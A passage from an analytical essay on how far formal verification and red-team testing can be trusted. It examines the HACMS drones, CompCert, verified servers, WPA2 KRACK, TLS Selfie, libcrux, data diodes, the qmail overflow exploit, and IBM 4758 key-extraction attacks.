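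The enforcement also did not depend on the method of attack. With administrator rights in Linux, the red team could use any technique it knew or could invent, and the partition would isolate Linux in the same way. Similarly, the helicopter's boundary program checked where the aircraft was heading, regardless of what had sent it there.

The order of the tests helps show what each defense contributed. In the first phase the quadcopter had no seL4, and attackers still couldn't get in by radio, mainly because of message authentication and memory-safe code. seL4's partitions mattered once the attackers started inside the system.

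Isolation can't make up for a missing requirement, though, and here the catalogues and the red team were useful. The helicopter got its authentication component partly because of the first round of attacks. That round also showed that any number of ground stations could request the helicopter's data, until sending it used up all the radio bandwidth. This could happen even in a perfectly isolated system that followed its rules exactly. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report, also mentions a replay attack that its testers found by hand. In a replay attack, someone records a genuine message and sends it again. Memory-safe code will process the copy without error unless it was designed to check for repeats.

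The builders explicitly excluded two threats. They couldn't stop an enemy from jamming the radio or flooding it with messages, so they promised only that the aircraft would detect the problem and follow a set procedure. They also assumed that an authorized operator may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft, because a military user might need to destroy it. If an attacker steals an operator's identity, they wrote, "no straightforward mitigation is possible".

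The second exclusion leaves out a good deal. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) considers an attack outside HACMS's scope, in which someone who controls the ground station, perhaps a disgruntled employee, sends genuine commands that are harmful in the circumstances. A drone built to the HACMS design would obey most of them. The paper proposes keeping the design's seL4 partitions and adding a monitor that checks whether each command is safe at that moment. The helicopter's boundary program offered a little protection, since it rejected routes outside the permitted area even when the legitimate ground station sent them.

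Some of the flaws that the red team found in the original vehicles also fell outside the programme's objectives, so the builders did not have to fix them. The managers excluded these flaws after seeing the attacks, which would be suspicious if they had then counted the original vehicles as secure. But they did so before the rebuilt vehicles were tested, so those tests can still count as evidence.

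### How far to trust the result

Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins said at a briefing that his team had proved its systems had no flaws an attacker could exploit, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, a brochure for the agency's tools, goes further, claiming that a mathematical proof of what software does "implies someone cannot hack it".

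The red team was more careful in its claims. Draper Laboratory credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end of the programme, and leaves the details to separate assessment reports. Cofer and colleagues say that the red team found no exploitable vulnerability in the *re-engineered* parts of either aircraft. Both statements can be true if the remaining flaws were in old code, in other vehicles or outside the agreed scope, but they don't show that the aircraft can't be hacked.

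DARPA also writes that the attackers on the helicopter "were mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck" in the camera's partition. That claim is wrong, or at least premature. Boeing had installed an Intel processor in the helicopter's mission computer because seL4 needed its virtualization hardware to contain Linux. When Klein and colleagues described the project, seL4's proofs were up to date only for certain 32-bit Arm processors, and even now none covers that Intel hardware. The quadcopter's Arm chip was closer to what the researchers had verified. On the helicopter, the red team faced a well-designed kernel without a finished proof for the version in use, so the team's failure to escape is evidence for the design and only indirectly for verification.

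Other unverified code caused problems even without an attacker. Drivers, the programs that operate hardware devices, delayed the builders more than anything else. One driver made the quadcopter fail under heavy load, and the builders fixed it only two weeks before the second-phase demonstration. Another made a clock run 33% slow. seL4's proof couldn't prevent either fault, and the drivers were hard to verify because manufacturers' descriptions of the hardware often contained errors.

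The red team knew the design better than almost any real enemy would, so its failure is stronger evidence that the aircraft was secure. But the team reported its findings after every phase, and the builders used them to improve the next version. Draper Laboratory says that these reviews found and eliminated many further vulnerabilities. By the last test, the aircraft had defences against the attacks this team had already thought of. A new team with the same access and six weeks to work would have provided a better check, and DEF CON was a poor substitute for that.

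The trials also covered only two aircraft and a few six-week periods, which is little evidence compared with AES's quarter-century of public attack. The programme had no comparison group in which other engineers received $18 million to secure the same aircraft with authentication, careful partitioning and conventional testing before facing the same red team.

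## Verified compilers, server software and Wi-Fi

In a study published in 2011, University of Utah researchers spent three years running randomly generated programs through eleven C compilers, one of which had a correctness proof. The other ten served as a comparison group, which HACMS lacked. Other researchers have since searched verified server software, Wi-Fi and cryptographic libraries for mistakes. Most of these researchers had no stake in the proofs and wanted to find bugs, so what they found is good evidence of where proven systems fail.

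### Random programs against eleven compilers

A faulty compiler can put a security hole into a program whose source code has none. To remove this risk, Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, a French research institute, wrote a C compiler called CompCert, along with a computer-checked proof of roughly this statement:

*If CompCert compiles a program without reporting an error, and the program has no undefined behaviour, then the machine code does only what the source code allows.*

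An operation has undefined behaviour if the C standard does not define its result, as when a program reads past the end of an array. CompCert may reject a program or produce slow code, but it must never silently produce wrong code.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Csmith starts with a single function and adds one piece at a time, such as a loop, an assignment or a call to another function, which it then writes too. It checks each new piece and discards any that could allow the program more than one correct result. This check is the hard part, because the 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 situations in which a compiler may choose among several results. A program that depends on any of these could give different answers under two correct compilers.

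Each program combined its variables into a checksum and printed it. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the majority's, that compiler was almost certainly wrong. This method would miss a mistake that all the compilers shared, but the researchers never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong answer.

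"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two leading open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. The commercial compilers did both within a few hours of testing. Ubuntu Linux shipped a version of GCC that compiled one comparison incorrectly, so that the program treated 1 as greater than 255.

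CompCert's wrong-code bugs were all outside the proven part. Six were in the front end, which reads the source code and prepares it for translation. One affected a function that checks whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but CompCert treated both sides as unsigned numbers, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295 and made the comparison false. Partly because of these bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover such conversions.

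Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. In one, CompCert issued an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number and can't go beyond 32,768. The model left out this limit, so the proof allowed an instruction the processor doesn't have. The assembler, which handles the next stage of translation, rejected it, so no faulty program resulted.

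The researchers then used about six years of processor time to test the version of CompCert under development in early 2011 and found no case where it compiled a program incorrectly. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in the middle stage, which rearranges a program to make it faster, but they found none in that stage of CompCert.

The totals exaggerate the difference. Yang and colleagues put most of their effort into GCC and LLVM, whose developers fixed bugs quickly, so more bugs turned up there. Ordinary testing also helped a lot. On a million random programs, LLVM's wrong-code rate fell from 7.5% in version 2.4 to 0.0002% in version 2.8, after its developers had fixed dozens of the reported bugs. Csmith doesn't generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the six years of testing are no evidence about those. But the researchers designed Csmith to stress a compiler's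 middle stage, and it found bugs there in every unverified compiler they tried. For the part of CompCert that the proof covered, this was a severe test in Mayo's sense.

### Three verified servers

Online services often keep copies of their data on several servers so that they can keep running when one crashes. The servers have to agree on what happened and in what order, even though messages between them may arrive late, twice or not at all. Programmers often get the protocols for this wrong.

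*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that have computer-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi aim to make a group of servers look to its users like one machine that handles requests one at a time. Chapar aims for a weaker guarantee, that nobody sees an effect before its cause, such as a reply before the message it answers. The researchers found 16 bugs over more than eight months of reading the code and running it while their tools duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and produced fake system errors.

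| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Layer joining the proven code to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Proven protocols | 0 |

The joining layer, called the shim, is usually only a few hundred lines long. Its bugs came from false assumptions about the outside world. Chapar's algorithms require a reliable network, but its shim sent updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets, so a duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data every thousand events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was on disk, so a crash in between could lose the data.

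An attacker could have exploited one of Verdi's bugs. The server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for them in users' text. A user who put a line break in the right place could make the server run an extra command.

One crash occurred in code that Verdi's developers had generated from a verified source. When a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing entries ran out of memory for its nested calls. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover how much of this memory it would use.

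Neither specification bug caused wrong results, but each could let a later mistake go undetected. IronFleet ignored duplicate requests, as a bank should if the network delivers the same payment order twice, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the feature part of what they had promised. In Chapar, a test meant to check that a user could see a photo checked a condition that was always true.

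All the bugs in the verification tools were in IronFleet's tools. Two could make the tools approve incorrect programs, one when the installed libraries were incompatible and the other when the operating system interrupted the process with a signal.

The researchers looked specifically for protocol errors, which are common even in mature unverified systems, and found none. But they examined only three research prototypes, and nobody knows how many bugs they missed. They found no shim bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts. Its developers had proved that every message would fit in a network packet, whereas oversized packets could crash Verdi's servers or stop them responding.

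### A Wi-Fi proof that stayed true

WPA2 is the security protocol that most Wi-Fi networks used in 2017. When a phone joins a network, it and the router already share a secret, usually derived from the Wi-Fi password. They use it to agree on a fresh session key in four messages:

1. The router sends the phone a random number.
2. The phone chooses a random number of its own, computes the session key from both numbers and the shared secret, and sends its number to the router with a tag that only someone who has the key could make.
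3. The router computes the same key, checks the tag, and sends the phone a second key for broadcast messages, along with a tag of its own.
4. The phone installs both keys, meaning that it gets ready to encrypt with them, and sends a confirmation. The router then installs the session key too.

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gives a formal proof for this handshake. Such proofs establish that the session key stays secret and that the phone and router are connected to each other rather than to an impostor.

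Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the key-reinstallation attack, or KRACK, in 2017. Vanhoef had been checking the Wi-Fi code of the OpenBSD operating system for another paper when he noticed the function that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. An attacker between the phone and the router can cause this by blocking the fourth message. The router gets no reply to its third message, so it sends that message again, and the phone installs the same session key a second time.

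This matters because the phone numbers its packets and mixes each number into the encryption, and reinstalling the key resets the count to zero. The phone then encrypts new packets with the same key and numbers as old ones. In effect, it XORs two messages *m₁* and *m₂* with the same string *k*, so the encrypted versions *c₁* and *c₂* satisfy

*c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂.*

An attacker who knows or can guess one message can read the other, and much internet traffic is predictable. On networks that used GCM, the attacker could also forge packets in both directions.

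Android 6.0 and many Linux machines fared worse. Their software wiped the session key from memory after installing it, apparently because of a remark in the Wi-Fi standard, so the repeated message made it install an all-zero key. The devices were then no longer using the key from the handshake, although that key was still secret.

Both properties from the formal analysis therefore still held during the attack. The researchers had modelled how the two sides agree on a key but not when they install it, so the proof did not rule out installing it twice.

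The first repairs were also based on informal arguments. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed one set of countermeasures in 2017, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. A year later the two researchers bypassed both. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020), Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger built the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks. It includes key installation, repeated messages and the sleep mode that phones use to save power, and it lets the attacker exploit any repeated packet number. Their automated prover found the reinstallation attacks when the model had no countermeasures. After adding some of the later countermeasures, they proved that the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides.

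Cremers and colleagues suggest that nobody had done this earlier because WPA2 is hard to analyse. Its standard is more than three thousand pages long, and mechanisms that look irrelevant to security share counters.

### TLS 1.3 and talking to yourself

The designers of TLS 1.3, released in 2018, invited formal analysis while they could still change the design. In 2016 Cas Cremers and three other researchers found that a proposed way for users to prove their identity late in a session would have let an attacker impersonate them, and the designers changed it. In 2017 Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Bruno Blanchet and Nadim Kobeissi published proofs about a later draft.

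Even so, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found a gap within a year of the final standard. TLS 1.3 lets two computers that already share a key use it to recognise each other, without the certificates that websites normally present. Suppose Alice's and Bob's computers share such a key, and either may start a connection. When Alice's computer tries to reach Bob's, an attacker intercepts the messages and sends them back. Alice's computer accepts incoming connections and has the right key, so every check succeeds. It connects to itself while Alice believes she has reached Bob. Drucker and Gueron called this the Selfie attack and demonstrated it on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

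The attacker doesn't learn the key or read any messages, but the attack can still do harm. If Alice were sending Bob a backup, for instance, it would end up on her own disk. The proofs had assumed that each shared key belongs to one client and one server that never swap roles. Many users of the protocol had no way of knowing this, and the IETF stated the assumption explicitly in guidance in 2022. Selfie affects only this uncommon way of using TLS, whereas key reinstallation affected nearly every Wi-Fi device, so early analysis seems to have helped. But TLS 1.3 also has a simpler design than WPA2, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the proofs.

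### How much of a verified library is verified?

Protocols and ciphers reach users through cryptographic libraries, several of which now come with proofs. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) describes two he helped build. One is HACL*, which researchers wrote in F*, a programming language designed for proofs, and compiled into C and assembly code that Firefox and Linux use. Its 245,000 lines of verified source compile to 135,000 lines of code, which need another 1,800 lines of unverified C to work on different machines.

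In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs to match. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, which makes up little more than 1% of the total. Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in servers, though the evidence here comes from one of the library's creators.

Libcrux is newer and covers the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company Cryspen developed it in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, and a tool called hax translates the code into F* for verification. Cryspen advertised "the highest level of assurance". In June 2026 it moved its cryptographic engineering into a spin-off, as its *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) explains.

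In February 2026 Kobeissi, who had worked with Bhargavan on the TLS proofs and now runs the security firm Symbolic Software, began publishing flaws in libcrux and a companion library, hpke-rs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen, nine of them in unverified code. One of these nine made libcrux give wrong outputs on some processors, which caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Bhargavan admits he introduced that bug, in fallback code that his test machines never ran. Another let a message counter in hpke-rs return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so it repeated numbers under the same key, as in the Wi-Fi attack.

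Bhargavan replied on 12 February that not all of libcrux was verified, that its documentation recorded which parts were, and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". The same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) described three errors in ML-KEM's specifications and proofs.

The clearest one concerns rounding. ML-KEM saves space by squeezing numbers between 0 and 3,328 into *d* bits and later expanding them again. To expand a number *y*, the standard requires

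*⌊(3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋,*

where the brackets mean rounding down. The specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹, probably because its author had copied the constant from the formula for squeezing. With *d* = 1, zero expands to 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software overstates the error slightly when it says that the two formulas disagree on every input. With *d* = 11, they agree on more than two-thirds of inputs, including zero.

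The specification for encryption also left out a step that converts numbers from one representation to another. In both cases the running code was right and the specification was wrong, so a complete proof that they matched was impossible. Nobody noticed because the developers had set the proof checker to accept that part without checking it. The remaining error was a lemma claiming that certain 12-bit numbers (which can be as large as 4,095) always fit into a single bit. The build system skipped checking this lemma because its module was slow to verify, but the project's status page listed the module as fully verified.

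Five days later, Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reported three more flaws in libcrux's ML-DSA implementation. In two, the running code departed from the standard. The third was an axiom in the proofs that misdescribed an Intel multiplication instruction. A proof checker that accepts a false axiom may then accept false theorems.

Bhargavan had written that developers must reverify all the code before merging any change. Symbolic Software searched the project and found no automated job that switched on the slow checks. If that is right, the routine was weaker than Bhargavan described, and running the existing checks would have exposed the false lemma. It is less clear how much of the library was checked. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a commentary sympathetic to Kobeissi, the checker verifies proofs for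 only 58.4% of the ML-KEM code that users deploy. It also quotes Bhargavan telling The Register, about the project's security notices, that "we did not do great with these advisories".

Kobeissi wasn't neutral by then, since Symbolic Software says the maintainers had blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes before adopting them. But anyone can check the rounding formula by hand. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified library and found the same types of failure in both, though the projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

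Users of verified software must also trust the verification tools. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines the 35 stages by which hax translates Rust into F* and describes ways the translation can distort the program, so that the proof applies to something slightly different from the code people run.

Verification has also protected people who never used these libraries. In *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, Bhargavan describes how work on libcrux's proofs exposed KyberSlash, a timing leak in several other implementations of ML-KEM's predecessor. Those implementations divided secret numbers, and division takes longer for some numbers than for others. The check that caught the leak bans such operations in the Rust source, but a compiler can still introduce a timing leak.

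### Which promises the defects defeated

None of these searches found a break inside the model of a fully machine-checked proof. A sound proof largely guarantees this, as with seL4's clean record. Most of the defects fall into the other two kinds of defeat.

| Defect | Kind of defeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert's front-end bugs | Assumption failure | The proof took the front end's output as correct |
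| Five shim bugs that gave wrong results | Assumption failure | The network, disk or user input did not behave as the proof required |
| Six bugs that only crashed or stalled Verdi or Chapar | Out of scope | Neither project tried to prove that its servers would keep responding |
| Selfie | Assumption failure | The same computer acted as client and server |
| Repeated numbers in hpke-rs | Assumption failure | The encryption mode's proof requires a fresh number for each message |

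The guarantee's narrow scope is a poor excuse for the crashes. People run several copies of a server to keep the service available, so a guarantee that doesn't cover availability omits much of what they wanted.

Key reinstallation could go under any of the three headings, depending on which security claim it is judged against. It was out of scope for the 2005 proof, which covered agreement on a key. For the encryption modes it was an assumption failure, because their proofs require that numbers never repeat. WPA2 as a whole is meant to keep traffic private from an attacker within radio range, so for WPA2 the attack was a break inside the model.

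The errors in libcrux's specifications and proofs don't fit under any of the headings. Nobody has used them in an attack, and where the checker had skipped a proof, there was no guarantee for an attacker to defeat, although a user who trusted the status page would have believed there was one.

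## Data diodes, qmail and hardware security modules

Some products get most of their security by leaving an attacker little to work with, which can protect a system even without a proof that it is secure. A data diode only passes data in one direction. The mail program qmail is small and keeps its inputs simple, and its author offered money to anyone who could break it. The IBM 4758, which banks used to guard their cryptographic keys, had a casing that resisted years of attack by university researchers, but it also accepted about 150 software commands, which gave attackers more to work with.

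### A link that carries light one way

A data diode joins two networks and lets data travel in only one direction. Intelligence agencies use diodes to bring information into a classified network without letting secrets out. Industrial plants install them facing the other way, so that engineers outside can watch the readings but can't send commands in.

*Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) describes a data diode made by the Dutch company Fox Crypto. Light from the sending network arrives through an optical fibre and strikes a photocell, which turns it into an electrical signal. The signal drives a light source, which sends light down another fibre to the receiving network. The port on that side has no photocell, so if someone on the receiving network shines light back into the fibre, the box cannot turn it into a signal.

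The box contains no software, firmware, programmable logic or memory, so an attacker has no program to exploit and no setting to change. However, the receiver can't acknowledge anything. Many internet protocols need acknowledgements, so operators have to use one that doesn't, such as UDP, and often put a computer on each side of the diode to translate. Those computers run ordinary software, which has the usual flaws.

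The Fox diode is certified at EAL7+, the top level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. At this level the maker has to supply a formal model of the security policy, a formal specification and a complete mapping from the design to the finished product. The internals must be as simple as possible. Evaluators test the whole product independently and search it methodically for weaknesses. This would be an enormous job for an operating system, but the diode's policy has only two rules: information may flow from the sending side to the receiving side, and it may not flow back. Arbit, a Danish company, says its own diode was one of only two IT products listed at EAL7+ when it was certified, and has since announced the diode's recertification.

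The threat model is just as short. It lists one threat, which is that someone on the receiving side sends data back through the diode, and three assumptions:

- The two networks have no other connection, except further diodes facing the same way.
- The owner guards the box as closely as the more sensitive of the two networks requires.
- Nobody on the receiving side can control the diode's power supply through the network.

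The assumption about power is needed because the diode sends a steady light back to the sending network to keep that link open. If someone on the receiving side could switch the power on and off, the light would blink, and an accomplice on the sending side could read the blinks like Morse code.

Fox wrote all this down in advance, and the promise is useful, but it covers only half of what most owners want. It excludes attacks that travel in the permitted direction. The diode passes on everything sent that way without interpreting it, and van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh list email and software updates among the uses. A malicious update can therefore enter a classified network and destroy its files, though it can't send them out through the diode. At an industrial plant, the diode points outward, so outsiders can't use it to tamper with the machinery, but spyware already inside can use it to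 send out the plant's secrets.

Certification is a weaker test than the one AES has faced. TrustCB's *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10* lists Fox as both the developer and the sponsor of the evaluation, and an evaluator who breaks a client's product doesn't gain the fame that a researcher would gain by breaking AES. Confidence in the diode comes more from its simplicity, which leaves little to examine, than from its certification.

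### Five hundred dollars for a hole in qmail

qmail receives email from other computers and delivers it to users' mailboxes. Daniel Bernstein, who later published the timing attack on AES, started writing it in 1995 because he was sick of the security holes in Sendmail, the most popular mail program of the time. Researchers announced fourteen more holes in Sendmail over the next two years.

In March 1997 Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in qmail, such as a way to take over another user's account. *The qmail security guarantee* excludes faults in the operating system and the network protocols, as well as denial-of-service attacks, which stop a service without stealing anything. That still left a valuable promise that nobody could use qmail to steal or corrupt other people's data. A group of users offered a further $1,000 for one year, and nobody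 won that either.

Bernstein followed seven design rules, the last of which was "Write bug-free code". Another was "Don't parse". Parsing means working out the structure of a piece of text, such as a list of commands. Programmers often get this wrong, so he gave qmail's internal files a format too simple to misread. He also divided qmail into separate programs that did not trust each other, and let only two of them run with full control of the machine.

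By 2007 more than a million mail servers ran qmail. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) doubled the reward and reconsidered his rules. He wrote that programmers can make progress by reducing bugs, code and the trusted computing base. qmail had done well on the first two. Its current version had 124,540 words of code, against 232,188 in a version of Sendmail from the same year. He knew of only four bugs in the qmail 1.0 releases, and none was a security hole.

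Daniel Bernstein, qmail's author, came to think that limiting each program's privileges had not helped at all. An attacker who took over the program that sends mail to other sites could not control the machine, but could read and alter everyone's outgoing mail, which qmail's security guarantee was supposed to prevent. All of qmail's code was still part of the trusted computing base.

Bernstein's example of untrusted code is a program that can only read a compressed photo and write an uncompressed one. An attacker who hijacks it with a malicious photo can make it produce any picture, but they could have done that by sending a different photo. The partition that isolated the camera software on DARPA's aircraft served much the same purpose.

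### The missing check

In May 2005 the security researcher Georgi Guninski reported that qmail could miscount very long pieces of text. qmail stored lengths as 32-bit numbers, which can't go above 4,294,967,295 (2³² − 1) and start again from zero if a program adds one more. When a text of *n* bytes outgrew its space in memory, qmail reserved a new space with an eighth to spare:

*new space = n + n/8, minus 2³² if the total reaches 2³².*

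If *n* is just below 2³², or 4 gigabytes, the total is about 2³² + 2²⁹. The counter keeps only the 2²⁹, so qmail reserves 512 megabytes and then copies nearly 4 gigabytes into that space. This is a buffer overflow of the kind the seL4 proof rules out.

The program needs more than 4 gigabytes of memory to get that far. A 32-bit processor can't normally give a single program that much, so the mistake was harmless on most computers when Bernstein released the code in 1998. Guninski's attack needed a 64-bit machine. Bernstein denied that it was a security hole, arguing that "nobody gives gigabytes of memory to each qmail-smtpd process", the program that receives mail from the internet. Some administrators agreed. Feizhou (2005), in *question on setting up an email server*, joked about being terribly worried for a server with 16 gigabytes of memory and no limits. Another member of the mailing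 list replied that a beginner with an oversized machine might well set no limits either.

Bernstein took the mistake more seriously in his retrospective, calling it the closest qmail had come to a security hole and warning that the same unchecked addition "in another context could easily have caused a disastrous bug".

qmail already contained such a context. In 2020 the security company Qualys came across the same mistakes during an audit, and Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) explains how to exploit one of them. Every qmail package that the researchers examined limited the memory of qmail-smtpd, to about 7 megabytes on Debian Linux. None limited qmail-local, the program that puts a message into a user's mailbox, though anyone on the internet can reach it by sending an email.

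The attack uses one enormous message:

1. The attacker sends an email with a header line of nearly 4 gigabytes. qmail-local reserves too little space for it, and the overflow corrupts the records that track which memory is in use.
2. Because of the false records, the program gives up part of the memory that holds its standard library, a collection of ready-made functions. The next header line fills the gap with the attacker's data.
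3. That data changes the address listed for the function that opens files, so that it leads to the function that runs commands.
4. qmail-local tries to open a file named after part of the recipient's address. It runs that part of the address as a command instead.

The attacker can therefore write the command into the address and run it as almost any user, but not as the administrator. The first of Bernstein's seven rules was that programs are not addresses. Debian had added a checking program that should have rejected such an address, but a bug in that program let the address through if the attacker left off the domain name.

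The target machine needed 8 gigabytes of memory and 4 gigabytes of disk space, which was not unusual by then. In *Short notes on qmail security guarantee*, Guninski (2020) pointed out that Samsung was selling phones with 12 gigabytes of memory. A month later, Qualys published a program that broke into a default, unpatched installation of qmail.

### Who broke the promise?

Bernstein did not pay. He told Qualys that his page had mentioned the assumption for many years, and that he ran every qmail service with a memory limit of about 12 megabytes and recommended the same to others. According to Qualys, he blamed the operating system's startup scripts. On this view, the attack was an assumption failure caused by the people who packaged qmail.

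Guninski replied that the installation instructions do not mention memory limits. The public warning seems to postdate his 2005 report, which came eight years after Bernstein offered the reward, and it covers only qmail-smtpd. Zalewski (2020), in *Short notes on qmail security guarantee*, accepted that a program's security may depend on unusual conditions, but argued that its developer must then make the program check them as it runs. This would not have been hard, since Qualys fixed the problem with four lines of code that refuse any request for 256 megabytes or more of memory.

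Guninski and Zalewski have the better case. Bernstein excluded operating-system faults because, he said, it would be silly to blame qmail if the machine was already vulnerable before anyone installed it. A machine with generous memory limits was not vulnerable to this attack until someone installed qmail. Under the 1997 guarantee, the exploit was therefore a break within qmail's threat model. It counts as an assumption failure only if one accepts a condition that Bernstein published after hearing of the flaw.

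Either way, the code had become less safe without changing. The file that Qualys patched was still dated June 1998, but cheap memory and 64-bit processors had removed the obstacle that once made the mistake harmless, and no one was responsible for noticing. A proof that assumed the obstacle was still there would also have stopped applying without warning. A line of code that checks this assumption avoids the problem because it fails visibly when conditions change.

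### A casing that nobody opened

Banks keep their most valuable cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which are small computers in armoured cases. The keys protect the PINs that customers type into cash machines. A module has to guard the keys even against the bank's own staff, so its designers must assume that an attacker can stand next to it.

The IBM 4758 was the leading module of the early 2000s. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes its defences. A plastic sheet with four overlapping zigzag conductors surrounds the electronics, and both sit inside a block of chemically similar material. An attacker who cuts or drills has trouble finding the conductors, and damaging them makes the device erase its keys. Sensors also trigger erasure if the device gets very cold or is bombarded with X-rays, since either could make memory chips hold their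 contents after the power goes off. Aluminium shielding and a filter on the power supply block the signals that power analysis would use.

Some of these defences answer particular techniques that people had used or proposed against earlier modules. The mesh is more general because it responds to a hole made by any tool. The 4758 was the first device of its kind to reach level 4 of FIPS 140-1, the US government's highest grade for tamper resistance. In *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, Ross Anderson recalls that he and his students at Cambridge tried hard to attack it between 2000 and 2005 but never worked out how to attack the hardware. The module's operating system was also formally verified.

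### Permitted commands in the wrong order

Programs at the bank send the module commands such as "create a key" or "encrypt this PIN". The commands never reveal a key directly. Outside the module, keys exist only in encrypted form, and the module is not supposed to reveal a secret to anyone unless at least two employees conspire.

Bond and Anderson (2001), in *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems*, give a simple example of what can go wrong, from an older design called the Visa Security Module. To set up a new cash machine, two employees each carry half of the information needed to make its key. One command creates such a share, and another XORs two shares together to form the key. A dishonest programmer can give the second command the same encrypted share twice. Since any value XORed with itself is zero,

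*K ⊕ K = 0,*

the module produces a key made entirely of zeros. The programmer then uses another permitted command to encrypt the bank's PIN key under this new key, as if to let a cash machine check PINs while the network is down. Anyone can decrypt the result, and with the PIN key the programmer can work out any customer's PIN from the account number.

The 4758 ran IBM banking software called the Common Cryptographic Architecture, or CCA, which was harder to exploit. It exported a key only when encrypted under a second key, called an exporter key. The attacker therefore needed an exporter key whose value they could discover. Clayton and Bond, in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, showed how a single employee could create such a key.

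The plan depends on two facts. A cheap machine can't quickly find one particular DES key, but finding any one of 16,384 (2¹⁴) keys takes 16,384 times less work. Triple DES, the stronger version that banks used, has keys with two halves, and if both halves are the same it is no stronger than plain DES. The employee needs permission to add a part to a key, which normally lets one of several people contribute their share. The attack then goes as follows:

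1. The employee asks for a random data key and XORs it with every number from 0 to 16,383. This gives 16,384 unknown keys, but anyone who learns one of them can calculate the rest. The employee has the module encrypt a block of zeros under each key and records the results.
2. The employee makes 16,384 exporter keys in the same way, each with two identical halves, and exports one of the data keys under all of them.
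3. The rules forbid exporting a full triple-DES key under such a weak key. The employee XORs different values into the two halves of an exporter key, which makes it look strong, and exports the PIN key under it.
4. At home, the employee searches for a key that turns zeros into one of the recorded results. This reveals the data keys. A second search uses the exported data key to find the exporter keys, and the right one decrypts the PIN key.

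Clayton and Bond built the search machine from a $995 circuit board that tested 33 million keys a second. Finding a particular DES key would have taken it nearly 35 years on average, but finding any one of the 16,384 keys took about 25 hours. They ran the attack twice in 2001, and each time the two searches together took less than a day and a half. They gave the time needed at the module as 10 minutes in their paper and about 20 minutes on the University of Cambridge website.

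The attack was outside what FIPS level 4 covered, so it did not affect the casing or its certificate. But it was within the bank's threat model. The CCA was meant to stop any one employee from taking the keys, and an employee with a single permission could take them using only commands that the module accepted.

In February 2002, IBM changed the software so that the person who approves a finished key could no longer alter it. While studying the attack, IBM's engineers also found that their code did not enforce the rule in step 3, so the employee could have skipped the disguise. Clayton and Bond doubted that the usual ways of analysing specifications or code would catch an attack that combined a mistake in the specification with one in the code.

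Later modules have had more conventional flaws. Anderson reports that in 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a buffer overflow in a Gemalto module by feeding unexpected inputs to a software copy of it. They used the flaw to install their own firmware on the real device and extract every secret.

### Commands, combinations and changing surroundings

| | Fox data diode | qmail | IBM 4758 with CCA |
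|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider can ask for | One operation | Mail delivery, with no limit on message size by default | About 150 commands |
| Analysis of combinations | None needed, since the device has no memory | Code review and testing, with no proof | Too little to protect shared control |
| What changed over time | The data and software on either side | Memory became cheap and 64-bit processors common | Searching for DES keys became cheap, and banks needed new commands |

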